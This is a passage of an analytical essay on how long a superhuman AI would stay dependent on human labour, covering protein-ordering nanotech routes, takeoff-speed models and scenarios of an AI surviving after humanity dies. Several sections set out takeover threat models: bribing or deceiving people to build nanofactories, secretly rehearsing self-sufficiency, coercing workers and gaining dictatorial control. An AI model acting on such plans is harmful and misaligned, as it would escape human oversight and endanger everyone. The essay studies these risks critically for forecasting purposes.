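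Their sharpest exchange was about the mail-order proteins. Hanson said that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needs without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky thought that a clever AI could invent excuses or pay bribes, and that laboratories already ordered proteins from outside. Hanson doubted that a few proteins would be enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky asked why not, since ribosomes, the structures in living cells that assemble proteins, are fairly general molecular factories and can replicate. Hanson answered that this assumed extraordinary intelligence, because a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's.

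Yudkowsky's next comment was about how much computing power a human-level mind needs. He did not describe the steps between the first proteins and a working industry or say how long they would take, though these were the details the argument most needed.

Hanson's argument also had a gap. He had doubted that fully automated manufacturing was feasible "in the absence of full AI". Yudkowsky, however, was assuming full AI. Hanson found the scenario extreme, which is a reason to give it a low probability, but he did not show at what step a superintelligence would fail. In *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003), he judged radical forms of nanotechnology less likely than conventional ones but more serious in their effects. He wrote that a local plant that could copy itself within a year might give its first developer a large and sudden advantage.

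### Later versions of the claim

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, gave a more detailed version of the protein route. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are working for an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a simple nanofactory, which builds better machinery, and that machinery builds "diamondoid bacteria". These are tiny machines with diamond-like structures that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air.

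Yudkowsky offered this plan as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. It needs people's help only once or twice, for the deliveries and the beaker. Critics of earlier versions had questioned whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. That objection became much weaker when the AI program AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins. But designing proteins that assemble themselves into a factory is a much bigger task, and AlphaFold 2's success does not show how many experiments it would take.

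The premise about development time is easier to see in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They guess that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology because it seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they do not expect the testing to take very long. They believe a superintelligence on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. At that speed, the three-day wait for a protein order would feel like 82 years. The AI could plan each experiment very carefully, and so might need fewer of them. But beyond that, faster thinking would hardly help, since nearly all the remaining time would be spent waiting for results.

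Yudkowsky and Soares have a good argument that microscopic, self-replicating factories are possible. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and many strains double in number in less than a day without human help. Evolution can change a design only through small steps that are each useful at the time, so engineers can probably improve on its designs, as they did by building aircraft that carry far more than any bird. But algae do not make computers, and an AI that depended on its replicators would need them to produce processors and memory as well as more replicators.

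Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, in which replicators that live on air and sunlight black out the sky in less than three days. They think some of its assumptions were wrong, and that the true figure might be anything from three hours to thirty days. This range hardly affects the length of the interval, because all these figures start from a working replicator, and developing one might take weeks or decades. They add in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that the book's main argument does not depend on nanotechnology, because they think a superintelligence would defeat humanity without it.

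### Epoch AI's missing half

Epoch AI's essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) is about this unknown development time. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it had automated AI research, a view much closer to Yudkowsky's than Hanson's was in 2008. But forecasters then tend to assume that enough brilliant AI workers could produce almost any technology within a few years. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, however clever the developer, and Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult the particular technologies are.

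The essay proposes a three-step procedure for finding out:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and which actuators (robots or other machines that act on the physical world) they control.
3. Estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

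For nanotechnology, the target might be a factory that can copy itself, including its control computer, from air, sunlight and common minerals. Somebody could then assume a million AIs as good as the best human scientists, thinking a hundred times as fast and sharing a thousand laboratories. The last step would require a list of the unsolved problems and of the experiments that have to wait for earlier results. That list would give the number of rounds in the table above, which is now a guess. They could also easily change the assumptions, for example by cutting the number of laboratories to a hundred, and see whether the answer moved from months to years.

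Epoch AI could think of only one public example of this kind of work, Damon Binder's study of energy production after AGI. At least one other piece, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, comes close to the question for nanotechnology. It critically reviews research on building structures atom by atom, with help from Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham on the experimental side. It considers how much machine learning might speed up the research, but ends with its author's best guess about whether an AI could manage it quickly, rather than an estimate from stated numbers of AIs and laboratories.

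Epoch AI also replies to the objection that nobody can predict technology so far ahead. In 1903, the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His equation was

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*M*/*m*)

where Δ*v* is the speed gained, *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *M* is the rocket's mass with fuel and *m* its mass without. To escape Earth's gravity, a rocket needs about 11.2 kilometres a second, ignoring losses on the way up. If the exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres a second, which good liquid fuels can manage, the fuelled rocket has to weigh about 16 times as much as the empty one. At 1 kilometre a second, which is nearer to gunpowder, it has to weigh about 73,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuel might work and that gunpowder would not, 41 years before a rocket reached space. The essay's other example is the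 writer Arthur C. Clarke, who was about 19 years early with the idea that three satellites at fixed points above the equator could relay signals to almost the whole world.

Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they succeeded, and that the record might look much worse with all the failed attempts included. The examples also show people foreseeing what could be built, while the procedure needs an estimate of how long building it would take. Tsiolkovsky worked out that space rockets were possible and roughly how to build them, but he could not have derived the 41 years from his equation. *Nanosystems* is work of the same kind, and 34 years later nobody has built Drexler's factory. This is only weak evidence about what AI could do, because few people worked on the factory and they thought at human speed. Still, estimating a development time is harder than showing that a design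 obeys the laws of physics, and the interval's length depends on the development time.

To people who object that nobody can model a superintelligence, Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to picture, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Otherwise, anyone who still expected nanotechnology to come quickly would have to explain what the smarter ones would do differently. Hanson could have asked Yudkowsky that in 2008, and it would have been a better question than whether a few proteins were enough.

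Without such an estimate, an interval of a few weeks is possible, but nobody has good grounds for calling it likely. Informed people disagree about when nanotechnology would arrive relative to other developments. Epoch AI quotes Cotra as expecting it a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs gets to work, while the research group Forethought places it last in an industrial build-up that begins with human labour. An AI could also become self-sufficient with ordinary robots and factories, so the interval would last no longer than those take, even if nanotechnology progressed slowly. Suppose someone gives nanotechnology a 20% chance of working within a year, and otherwise expects robots to need ten years. Their median interval is still ten years, but they should plan for a one-in-five chance that it lasts a year or less.

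## How takeoff models treat software, chips and factories

Making AI self-sufficient with ordinary robots and factories would take less time if more of them already existed when AI reached human level. Few models of takeoff speed address this directly, but each rests on an assumption about whether AI needs new chips and factories to keep improving. That assumption largely determines how much work people would still be doing when superintelligence arrived.

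### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano proposed in 2018 that takeoff counts as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. AI Impacts quotes a more general version, in which an eight-year doubling also comes before a two-year doubling. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would drastically change the economy.

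Christiano argued that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a better one, so somewhat weaker AI should come before extremely powerful AI. He also thought the weaker AI would affect the economy almost as much. Companies would use it, and output might be growing by 50% a year before anyone had AI that could double output in a year. He thought this fitted the history of technology well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

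The best counterargument Christiano knew of was that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had far less effect on the world. If AI just short of human level were equally limited, it would earn little, and the economy would change only once AI reached human level. Christiano found the comparison weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for being good at science, whereas developers try to make AI useful. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain had given humans abilities in many fields at once, so a small change to an AI might do the same. He also doubted that weaker AI would get far in a regulated economy. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approving and making it takes months. He expected output to keep growing by about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone.

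Christiano later gave a calculation in a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can do exactly the work people do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81, so the total had nearly doubled over those four years. Tripling is therefore roughly the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output quadruples each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 0.5, and the total has grown by only 50% over the previous four years.

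Actual growth is close enough to this boundary that takeoff could fall on either side. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing about 4.1 times a year. If AI output kept growing that fast, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, but growth rates usually fall as an industry gets bigger. People and AI also produce more together than they would separately, which slows takeoff by spreading the gains over more years. Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but most of that was for cases near the boundary.

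If Christiano is right that takeoff will be slow, the physical economy will probably change a great deal before superintelligence arrives. Doubling world output would take more electricity, buildings and machines as well as more software. Companies would have several years to automate mines and chip factories, using a lot of new wealth and increasingly capable AI.

The doubling test doesn't guarantee this, though. Christiano accepts that some reasonable measures of output could show a fast takeoff while others show a slow one, depending largely on the value assigned to AI research. If most of the new output were research and other desk work, the world economy could double while human electricians still repaired the grid.

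### Davidson's model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used a simulation to estimate takeoff speed. He measured the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. AI counted as able to do a task if companies could profitably hand the task over to it within a year and there were enough chips to replace everyone who did it. Davidson called this period takeoff, but it ends at roughly human-level AI, which is where Bostrom's takeoff begins.

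The central quantity in the model is effective compute, which combines the amount of calculation used to train an AI with the quality of the training methods:

effective compute = software × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

If better software halves the calculation needed to train a given AI, effective compute doubles. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them, but the evidence for this was weak. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much calculation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that going from 20% of tasks to all of them might take two more jumps of that size, or a factor of about 90,000. An estimate based on the relationship between brain size and IQ in humans was only about 100. Davidson considered anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100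 million plausible.

The next step was to estimate how quickly effective compute would grow. In a simple version of the model, people did all the research and invested more as AI became more impressive. Effective compute then roughly tripled each year and crossed the gap in eight years. Adding some bottlenecks raised that to twelve years, and then letting AI do part of the research cut it to five.

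That last reduction comes from a feedback loop. If AI does a fraction *a* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *a*). Running huge numbers of AIs on the automated tasks raises that factor further, up to about 1/(1 − *a*)³ on Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks slow research. Research therefore goes 2 to 8 times as fast with half the tasks automated, and 4 to 64 times as fast with three-quarters automated.

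A toy version of the model shows how much time this saves. Let *x* be the fraction of the distance to full automation that remains, and suppose that progress speeds up in proportion to 1/*x*:

d*x*/d*t* = −1/*x*

Going from *x* = *f* to zero then takes *f*²/2 units of time, whereas at a constant speed of 1 it would take *f*. Davidson's starting point of 20% automation corresponds to *f* = 0.8, so the time is 0.32 units instead of 0.8. Automation therefore makes this stretch 2.5 times as fast, close to the reduction from twelve years to five in the full simulation.

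Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. Davidson kept a median of three years but widened the range to 0.3–20 years to allow for sudden jumps in ability and for delays missing from the model. Superintelligence would probably follow within another year, because AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

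None of these figures includes the time to automate physical work. Davidson counted any part of a job that the brain does as cognitive. For plumbers, that includes finding the leak, choosing a repair and deciding how to move their hands, but not moving them. AI could therefore do 100% of cognitive work while every plumber, miner and fab technician still had a job, perhaps taking instructions from it. The three years are an estimate of how soon the interval might begin after AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, not of how long it would last.

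The model did include physical equipment as a limit on growth. Davidson assumed that machines do a fixed share of tasks, which neither people nor AIs could do without them. On that assumption, Davidson's "wild guess" was that with unlimited human-level AIs but no additional machines, world output would rise about sixfold, while research on computer hardware would go about 100 times as fast. On those numbers, AI could make rapid progress in designing chips and robots long before the world had factories to make many of them.

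### Newer models

The inputs to Davidson's model soon went out of date. *Takeoff speeds update* reran it with newer data showing effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. It also assumed that AI from late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Together, these changes moved the model's predicted date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030.

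In the update's central scenario, that happens by the end of 2028. By then the major problems in robotics are solved, but factories haven't yet made enough robots. For many people, the best-paid jobs are "acting as robot bodies for AIs", moving and assembling parts for the next generation of machines. People do this work because a company can hire a person much sooner than it can build a robot factory. The label "full automation" is therefore misleading, since only the cognitive part of these jobs has been automated.

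Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a later model that also combines AI research with economic growth. It makes rapid expansion of computing equipment and other physical capital costly, which limits how fast its simulated economy can add factories. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investors in the model put a lot of money into fabs and data centres while AI still adds little to output. Some of the stack could therefore be built before human-level AI arrives. But a new fab reduces AI's dependence on people only if machines run it, since a fab staffed by people gives AI more chips but also increases the number of workers it needs.

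Some newer work focuses on software. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which its developers revised in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), originally left out automated hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. Such models can give a date for superintelligence but can't show whether people or machines would be running the mines by then.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. This happens only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. The paper estimates that progress would meet this condition if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the productivity gain per point has been roughly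 9%, and it seems to be rising. On that rough estimate, a software-only takeoff had not begun by September 2026 but could begin soon.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more useful for estimating AI's dependence on people because it separates AI progress into feedback loops with different physical requirements. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and data, which leads to better AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, and then runs on the better chips that result, which improves it. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips.

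Each loop has a delay between doing the work and benefiting from it. A new leading model takes about three months to train, although smaller improvements to an existing model can take days. A new chip technology takes many months to help, because fabs have to adopt it and then produce a significant number of chips. Increasing chip production requires new fabs, which take years to build.

Only the chip-production loop requires machines to take over physical work. In the software loop, AI runs on the chips it already has, and people can keep supplying power and spare parts. In the chip-technology loop, human technicians can install AI-designed equipment and make AI-designed chips in existing fabs. But increasing the number of chips without people means automating every step of creating and running a new fab, including mining and transporting the materials and building the factory. Self-sufficient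 AI would also need robots to maintain its power stations and data centres.

Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in roughly this order: software, chip technology, chip production. AI companies can watch their own programmers and collect whatever training data they need. Chip engineers are harder to learn from because they work for other companies and much of their knowledge is tacit. Their work also requires physical experiments to check the results. Chip production involves the widest range of tasks, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

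The slowest loop is also the most likely to accelerate once machines do all the work. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assess each loop with a number *r*, the number of times output doubles when the total effort put in doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. Suppose total effort doubles from 200 units to 400. Increasing it by 1% now takes four units instead of two, so growth speeds up only if output has more than doubled.

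One estimate of *r* for software is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so acceleration could easily fail to happen. The suggested value for chip technology is about 4, before a further reduction for physical limits. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives *r* = 1, and any improvement in robot design raises it. Scarcer ores would lower it, but in the past better mining methods have more than made up for scarcer ores.

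| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Who does the physical work | Chance of accelerating by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a model | People | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip research and design | Many months to adopt the technology and make chips | People | About 65% |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running fabs | Years to build fabs | Robots | About 80% |

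These probabilities are rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. They also don't measure how fast the loops would run, because a loop can accelerate for a long time and still be slow if its first rounds take years.

Many models use equations in which improvement happens continuously, and some of these equations reach infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can't happen if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, however large the improvements are. The rounds have to keep getting shorter. If every round of fab building took three years, ten rounds would take thirty years. If the first took three years and each later round took half as long as the one before, all ten would take just under six years. No real process could keep halving its round time forever, and Ord expects explosive growth to end when the rounds can't get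 any shorter.

Each round of improvement is shorter for software than for chips or factories, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either could slow it down. If software progress stalled before AI reached superintelligence, further progress would require more chips, and therefore more fabs.

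Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible, and they lead to quite different intervals:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip design can't sustain acceleration by themselves. Progress continues at roughly the pace of 2020–2024 until automated chip production gets going, and then becomes extremely fast. AI would have replaced much of the human labour in the stack before it became vastly superhuman.
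- In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly until effective compute has grown about 1,000-fold, then slows down. Further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. Human-level AI might depend on people for many years, but superintelligence might not depend on them for long.
- In the rapid scenario, software progress multiplies effective compute by a million or more within months. Superintelligence arrives while people still do most of the physical work, and then uses its better technology to shorten the delays in making chips and building fabs.

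### Why a faster takeoff could lengthen or shorten the interval

In a fast takeoff, most robots and automated factories would be built after superintelligence arrived, while in a slow one, companies could build many of them along the way and learn from their failures. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in six months, for example, every chip factory working at the end would be one people had started building years earlier.

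But superintelligence might also be much better at the build-out. It could design robots that are easier to make, find ways to refit old factories and give millions of human workers precise instructions. The more it could do this, the less industry's late start would matter.

A simple example shows how these effects compare. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose AI becomes self-sufficient after ten doublings of automated capacity, meaning the amount of the stack's physical work that machines can do without people. That is roughly a thousandfold increase. Each doubling takes two years before human-level AI and one year afterwards. "Takeoff" here has Davidson's meaning, the run-up to human-level AI. If it lasts *T* years and each later doubling takes *d* years, then:

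years of dependence after human-level AI = (10 − *T*/2) × *d*

Five of the ten doublings happen during a ten-year takeoff, and the remaining five take a year each. Only half a doubling happens during a one-year takeoff, which leaves 9.5. If superintelligence follows almost immediately and halves the doubling time to six months, those 9.5 doublings take 4.75 years.

| Takeoff | Doublings left at human-level AI | Time per later doubling | Years of dependence | Years from start of takeoff to self-sufficiency |
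|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 5 | 1 year | 5 | 15 |
| One year | 9.5 | 1 year | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| One year, with help from superintelligence | 9.5 | 6 months | 4.75 | 5.75 |

The fast takeoff can nearly double how long AI depends on people after reaching human level, but AI still becomes self-sufficient earlier. Without any help from superintelligence, this takes 10.5 years in the fast takeoff and 15 in the slow one. People who wanted more time to prepare would therefore be better off with the slow takeoff, even though it leaves only five years between human-level AI and self-sufficiency.

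In this example, superintelligence needs to make the build-out only about 1.9 times as fast for the two intervals to be equal, which seems modest for something far cleverer than any engineer. The comparison assumes that superintelligence doesn't also speed things up after the ten-year takeoff. That is reasonable if, as the slow view holds, it can't arrive until machines have automated most of the stack. If it arrived straight after human-level AI in the ten-year case too, and halved the doubling time, the five years would become 2.5.

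The advantage of a slow takeoff also depends on robots being useful before human-level AI. If the robots were too clumsy to be worth buying, a ten-year takeoff might complete no doublings, and AI would depend on people for another ten years. Capacity is also a crude measure, because a thousand times as many mining robots would not help much if only people could repair the lithography machines.

The fast case needs 9.5 doublings in 4.75 years, which at today's speeds is only enough time to build one generation of new fabs. Superintelligence would have to build fabs several times faster than people do, or get far more automation out of the existing ones. Whether it could do either depends on how quickly robots can build and install other robots, which none of these takeoff models estimates in detail.

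## Could human-level AI survive if everyone died?

Takeoff models assume that people stay around to build and repair things while machines gradually take over. In Cotra's harsher test of self-sufficiency, everyone dies and the AI has only the machines that already exist. Other writers have used the same thought experiment to argue about whether an AI of roughly human ability would survive, and their answers range from two weeks at most to indefinitely.

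### Heninger's argument

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argued in 2023 that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI. He was responding to a line in Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* that compares losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. Heninger pointed out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone in a society like today's fell dead, nobody would run the power plants or make and install replacement parts. The GPUs would eventually wear out, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones would have died with the engineers.

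Heninger accepted that an AI might work out how to do all these jobs by itself, but said it could not be confident of succeeding until it had tried, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's would greatly reduce the risk, but the AI would still have to learn the skills, and most people find such work hard to learn even though they have good hands.

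The AI could also practice surviving without people while they were still alive, but Heninger thought they would probably notice. It is much easier to tell whether a superintelligent AI is making chips or running its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals. He worried, though, that people might ask an AI to test whether it could recreate itself, for example by designing self-copying space probes, and he called such a request obviously dangerous.

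This is probably the weakest of his replies, because companies have their own reasons to want AI that can run a fab. Rehearsing in secret would be difficult today, but it might be unnecessary in ten years, because an AI that learned the work at a chipmaker's request could practice openly.

The AI could also try to get around the problem by coercing or persuading the workers. Heninger replied that it would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and they live all over the world. That seems much harder than winning over a small group it had picked.

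Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. Heninger answered that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to kill everyone, since the usual argument is that long-term goals would motivate an AI to seize as many resources as it can. He did not rule out an AI committing murder-suicide, because some people do.

Heninger therefore gives a reason for a careful AI to wait, but he doesn't show that an AI that acted too soon would die. One reader complained that Heninger hadn't tried to imagine being an AI that wanted to solve these problems, and so had missed obvious ways to reduce them. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

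### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, predicted in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that AI able to survive indefinitely without people would arrive almost as soon as human-level AI did.

Byrnes also expects a fast takeoff. He thinks a new kind of AI will go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, perhaps much less, in a world otherwise much like today's. Machines would have taken over very little of the production stack by then, but Byrnes still expects AI to depend on people only briefly, because he thinks it could survive with a tiny part of the stack and rebuild the rest later.

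In the comments, a critic objected that robots and solar cells depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Byrnes replied with a scenario in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and remotely operates two robots. He asked what exactly would break in weeks or months.

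The robots start by scavenging. Each chip and solar panel they bring back can run another copy of the AI. Byrnes expects decent GPUs in every house on the street and thinks there are hundreds of millions more in big data centres. Solar panels can last 30 years. He also cites reports of GPUs lasting for decades, and the AI would have good reason to keep them cool and free of dust.

If one copy of the AI fits on one GPU, the AI could make the existing supply last much longer by running fewer copies at once. Suppose the robots can reach 200 million GPUs and each lasts six years in use, the middle of AI Impacts' range. If the AI ran all of them at once, they would be gone in about six years. Running one million at a time would make them last 1,200 years if the spares kept perfectly in storage, but some would deteriorate, so the actual time would be shorter.

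The robots also have to repair each other and build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes noted that students have built remotely operated robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, even though they have no fingers. Engineers have also made impressive mechanical hands from widely available parts. Byrnes doesn't expect the AI to need a research programme to learn to control such robots, because a person can get much better at operating an unfamiliar robot within a few hours.

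Building a robot is much harder than cooking a meal, though. In an earlier discussion of the same idea, another commenter suspected that the robots would lose reliability and finesse with each round of copying, while the first one wore out from the work.

A small calculation shows how much this would matter. Say each of the first two robots builds three working robots before it wears out, and each generation is 10% worse at building than the one before. A robot in generation *n* then builds this many:

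3 × 0.9^*n*

The number falls below one at generation 11, and the population shrinks from then on. But that generation would contain about 1,100 robots, so the AI would have had many workers and many chances to improve its tools before the decline began. The project is more vulnerable at the start. If the first two robots made fewer than one working copy each, or were both destroyed in the same accident, it would probably end there. Byrnes had agreed in the earlier discussion that a single robot wouldn't get much done.

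The last step is to make new chips. Byrnes granted that this would take a long while, but said the AI would have "all the time in the world". He also thinks a minimal chip industry would be much simpler than the real one, which companies have designed to be cheap at large scale. His example is electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit with a narrow beam of electrons instead of printing a whole area at once with light. It can draw finer details than extreme ultraviolet machines, and Byrnes believes the equipment is vastly easier to build. But it is so slow that matching a modern fab's output might take millions of machines in warehouses covering square kilometres. No company would pay for so many machines, but an AI with no competitors might still build them.

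Human-level AI would need far fewer machines just to replace worn-out chips. A population running on one million chips that last six years each would have to make about 167,000 a year. Assuming 60 chips fit on a wafer and one machine needs 300 days to draw all the layers of a wafer, about 2,300 machines would be enough.

Lithography is only one stage of chipmaking. The AI would also need very pure silicon and tools to deposit, etch and clean each layer, and Byrnes did not work out how much simpler those could be. As a fallback, he suggested that robots could grow brain-like computing devices in vats from plants and oxygen. Brains prove that such devices can exist, but, as with nanotechnology, we can't infer from that how long it would take to develop one.

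### The power runs out first

The critic answered that the AI would lose power before it could make chips. Power grids would realistically collapse within days, and within two weeks at most the AI would have no electricity to run its GPUs, so it could hardly rebuild industry.

This is a good objection if the AI runs in an ordinary data centre. Una, the power-plant engineer, expected no more than a few abandoned sites in North America to still supply power after a week. Diesel generators might not help for long. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) gives a 40% failure rate for emergency generators at sites such as hospitals and military bases. With nobody to refill the tanks and check the oil, most would last no more than a day or two, though data centres may have better ones.

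But Byrnes had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need the grid. He acknowledged that home solar systems like those in his area switch off when the grid goes down. He argued that a resourceful electrical engineer could get round this with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panel, so an AI of von Neumann's ability should manage it too.

The critic had not realised the AI in the scenario was off the grid. On that assumption, the critic agreed it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

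Byrnes and the critic still disagreed about whether a real AI would start from such a good position. The critic expected the first powerful AIs to need much more computing power than Byrnes expected, which would tie them to large power supplies. The critic thought they would then have to automate much of the economy before they could do without people, which would take months or years rather than days or weeks. Byrnes had asked why an AI could not gain dictatorial control over people as Stalin did. The critic did not deny that it could, but pointed out that Stalin was willing to wait and never had to create a civilisation from almost nothing.

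Much of this disagreement comes down to a race between decay and repair. If the old power supply lasts *D* days and the robots can connect *r* kilowatts of new supply a day, the AI will have *rD* kilowatts when the old supply stops. To keep running, it needs:

*rD* ≥ power for one copy of the AI and its robots

An AI could improve its chances by preparing. Una said that human operators with some warning would cut off whole districts, switch off less important alarms and divide the grid into islands so that a failure in one couldn't spread to the others. An AI with access to the controls could do the same, and an island around a hydroelectric dam might last for weeks. National Geographic estimates that a microgrid, a small local network that combines solar or wind power with batteries and automatic controls, could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. A data centre with its own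 microgrid could make *D* large enough for the robots to do useful work, but people would probably have to build it first.

### How much computing one AI needs

Byrnes's scenario depends on how much computing power the AI needs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he wrote that the scenario "basically falls apart" if every remotely operated robot needs a data centre with 10,000 high-end GPUs. He thought there was a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090, a top consumer GPU at the time, could run an AI as capable as von Neumann at human speed.

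Byrnes bases his estimate on the brain, where signals cross synapses, the connections between nerve cells, perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ times a second. He counts each crossing as one arithmetic operation, which gives at most 10¹⁴ operations a second. An RTX 4090 can do about 8.3 × 10¹³. He thinks the true requirement could be around 100 times lower, because an AI could use the brain's methods without imitating every nerve cell, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating a pocket calculator's circuits. He doesn't justify the factor of 100.

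The AI also has to fit in the GPU's memory. Byrnes estimates that a brain holds no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, and an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. A computer engineer allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections, or 68 terabytes, and concluded that the AI would need 960 data-centre GPUs.

Another objection, from a commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is that a gaming GPU imitating the brain might run far below its advertised speed. A GPU reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, but the brain's activity is sparse, meaning that only a few connections are active at any moment.

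Forecasters on the website Metaculus also expected human-level AI to need much more computing power than Byrnes did. When he wrote, the median of 108 forecasts was that AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second five years after it was first demonstrated. That is the top speed of about 3,600 RTX 4090s. Byrnes thought this was at least 3,000 times too high, even though the Metaculus question sets a much lower bar for human-level AI than he does.

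The table shows what these estimates would mean for two robots that can connect ten solar panels a day. The figures are based on 450 watts per GPU and an average of 70 watts per panel over a day and night. They leave out batteries, cooling and the power the robots use.

| Estimate | GPUs for one AI | Power needed | Solar panels | Time to connect them | Copies on 200 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
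| Byrnes | 1 | 0.45 kW | 7 | Less than a day | 200 million |
| Computer engineer | 960 | 0.43 MW | 6,200 | 1.7 years | 208,000 |
| Metaculus median | 3,600 | 1.6 MW | 23,000 | 6 years | 55,000 |
| The case Byrnes says would sink his story | 10,000 | 4.5 MW | 64,000 | 18 years | 20,000 |

If Byrnes's estimate is right, the robots could finish before the grid failed. Under any of the other estimates, two robots would be far too slow, and the AI would need thousands of robots or a large independent power supply from the start. The AI could save power by thinking more slowly, but even at a tenth of human speed, it would still need about 2,300 panels in the Metaculus case, or nearly eight months of work.

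Byrnes's estimate also doesn't apply to today's leading AI models, which run on data-centre servers. His low figure is for a brain-like kind of AI that nobody has built yet, and he doesn't expect language models ever to become superintelligent. In 2023 he was describing this brain-like AI after a few years of work to make it more efficient. Those years could count as part of the interval, although he has since said that most of the easy efficiency gains would probably come before the new AI looked impressive. If language models reach human level first, the critic's deadline of a few days is closer to the truth.

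Even if Byrnes is right, the AI he describes would not pass Cotra's test on the day everyone died. Human-level AI could still need people for years by her standard, even if it needed them for almost no time by his, which is the ability to survive.

### Whether the AI would have to hurry

The policy research organisation RAND came to a similar question from the other direction. Its researchers asked what an AI would need in order to cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove it wrong. They decided that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible, and that an AI would need four things:

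- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

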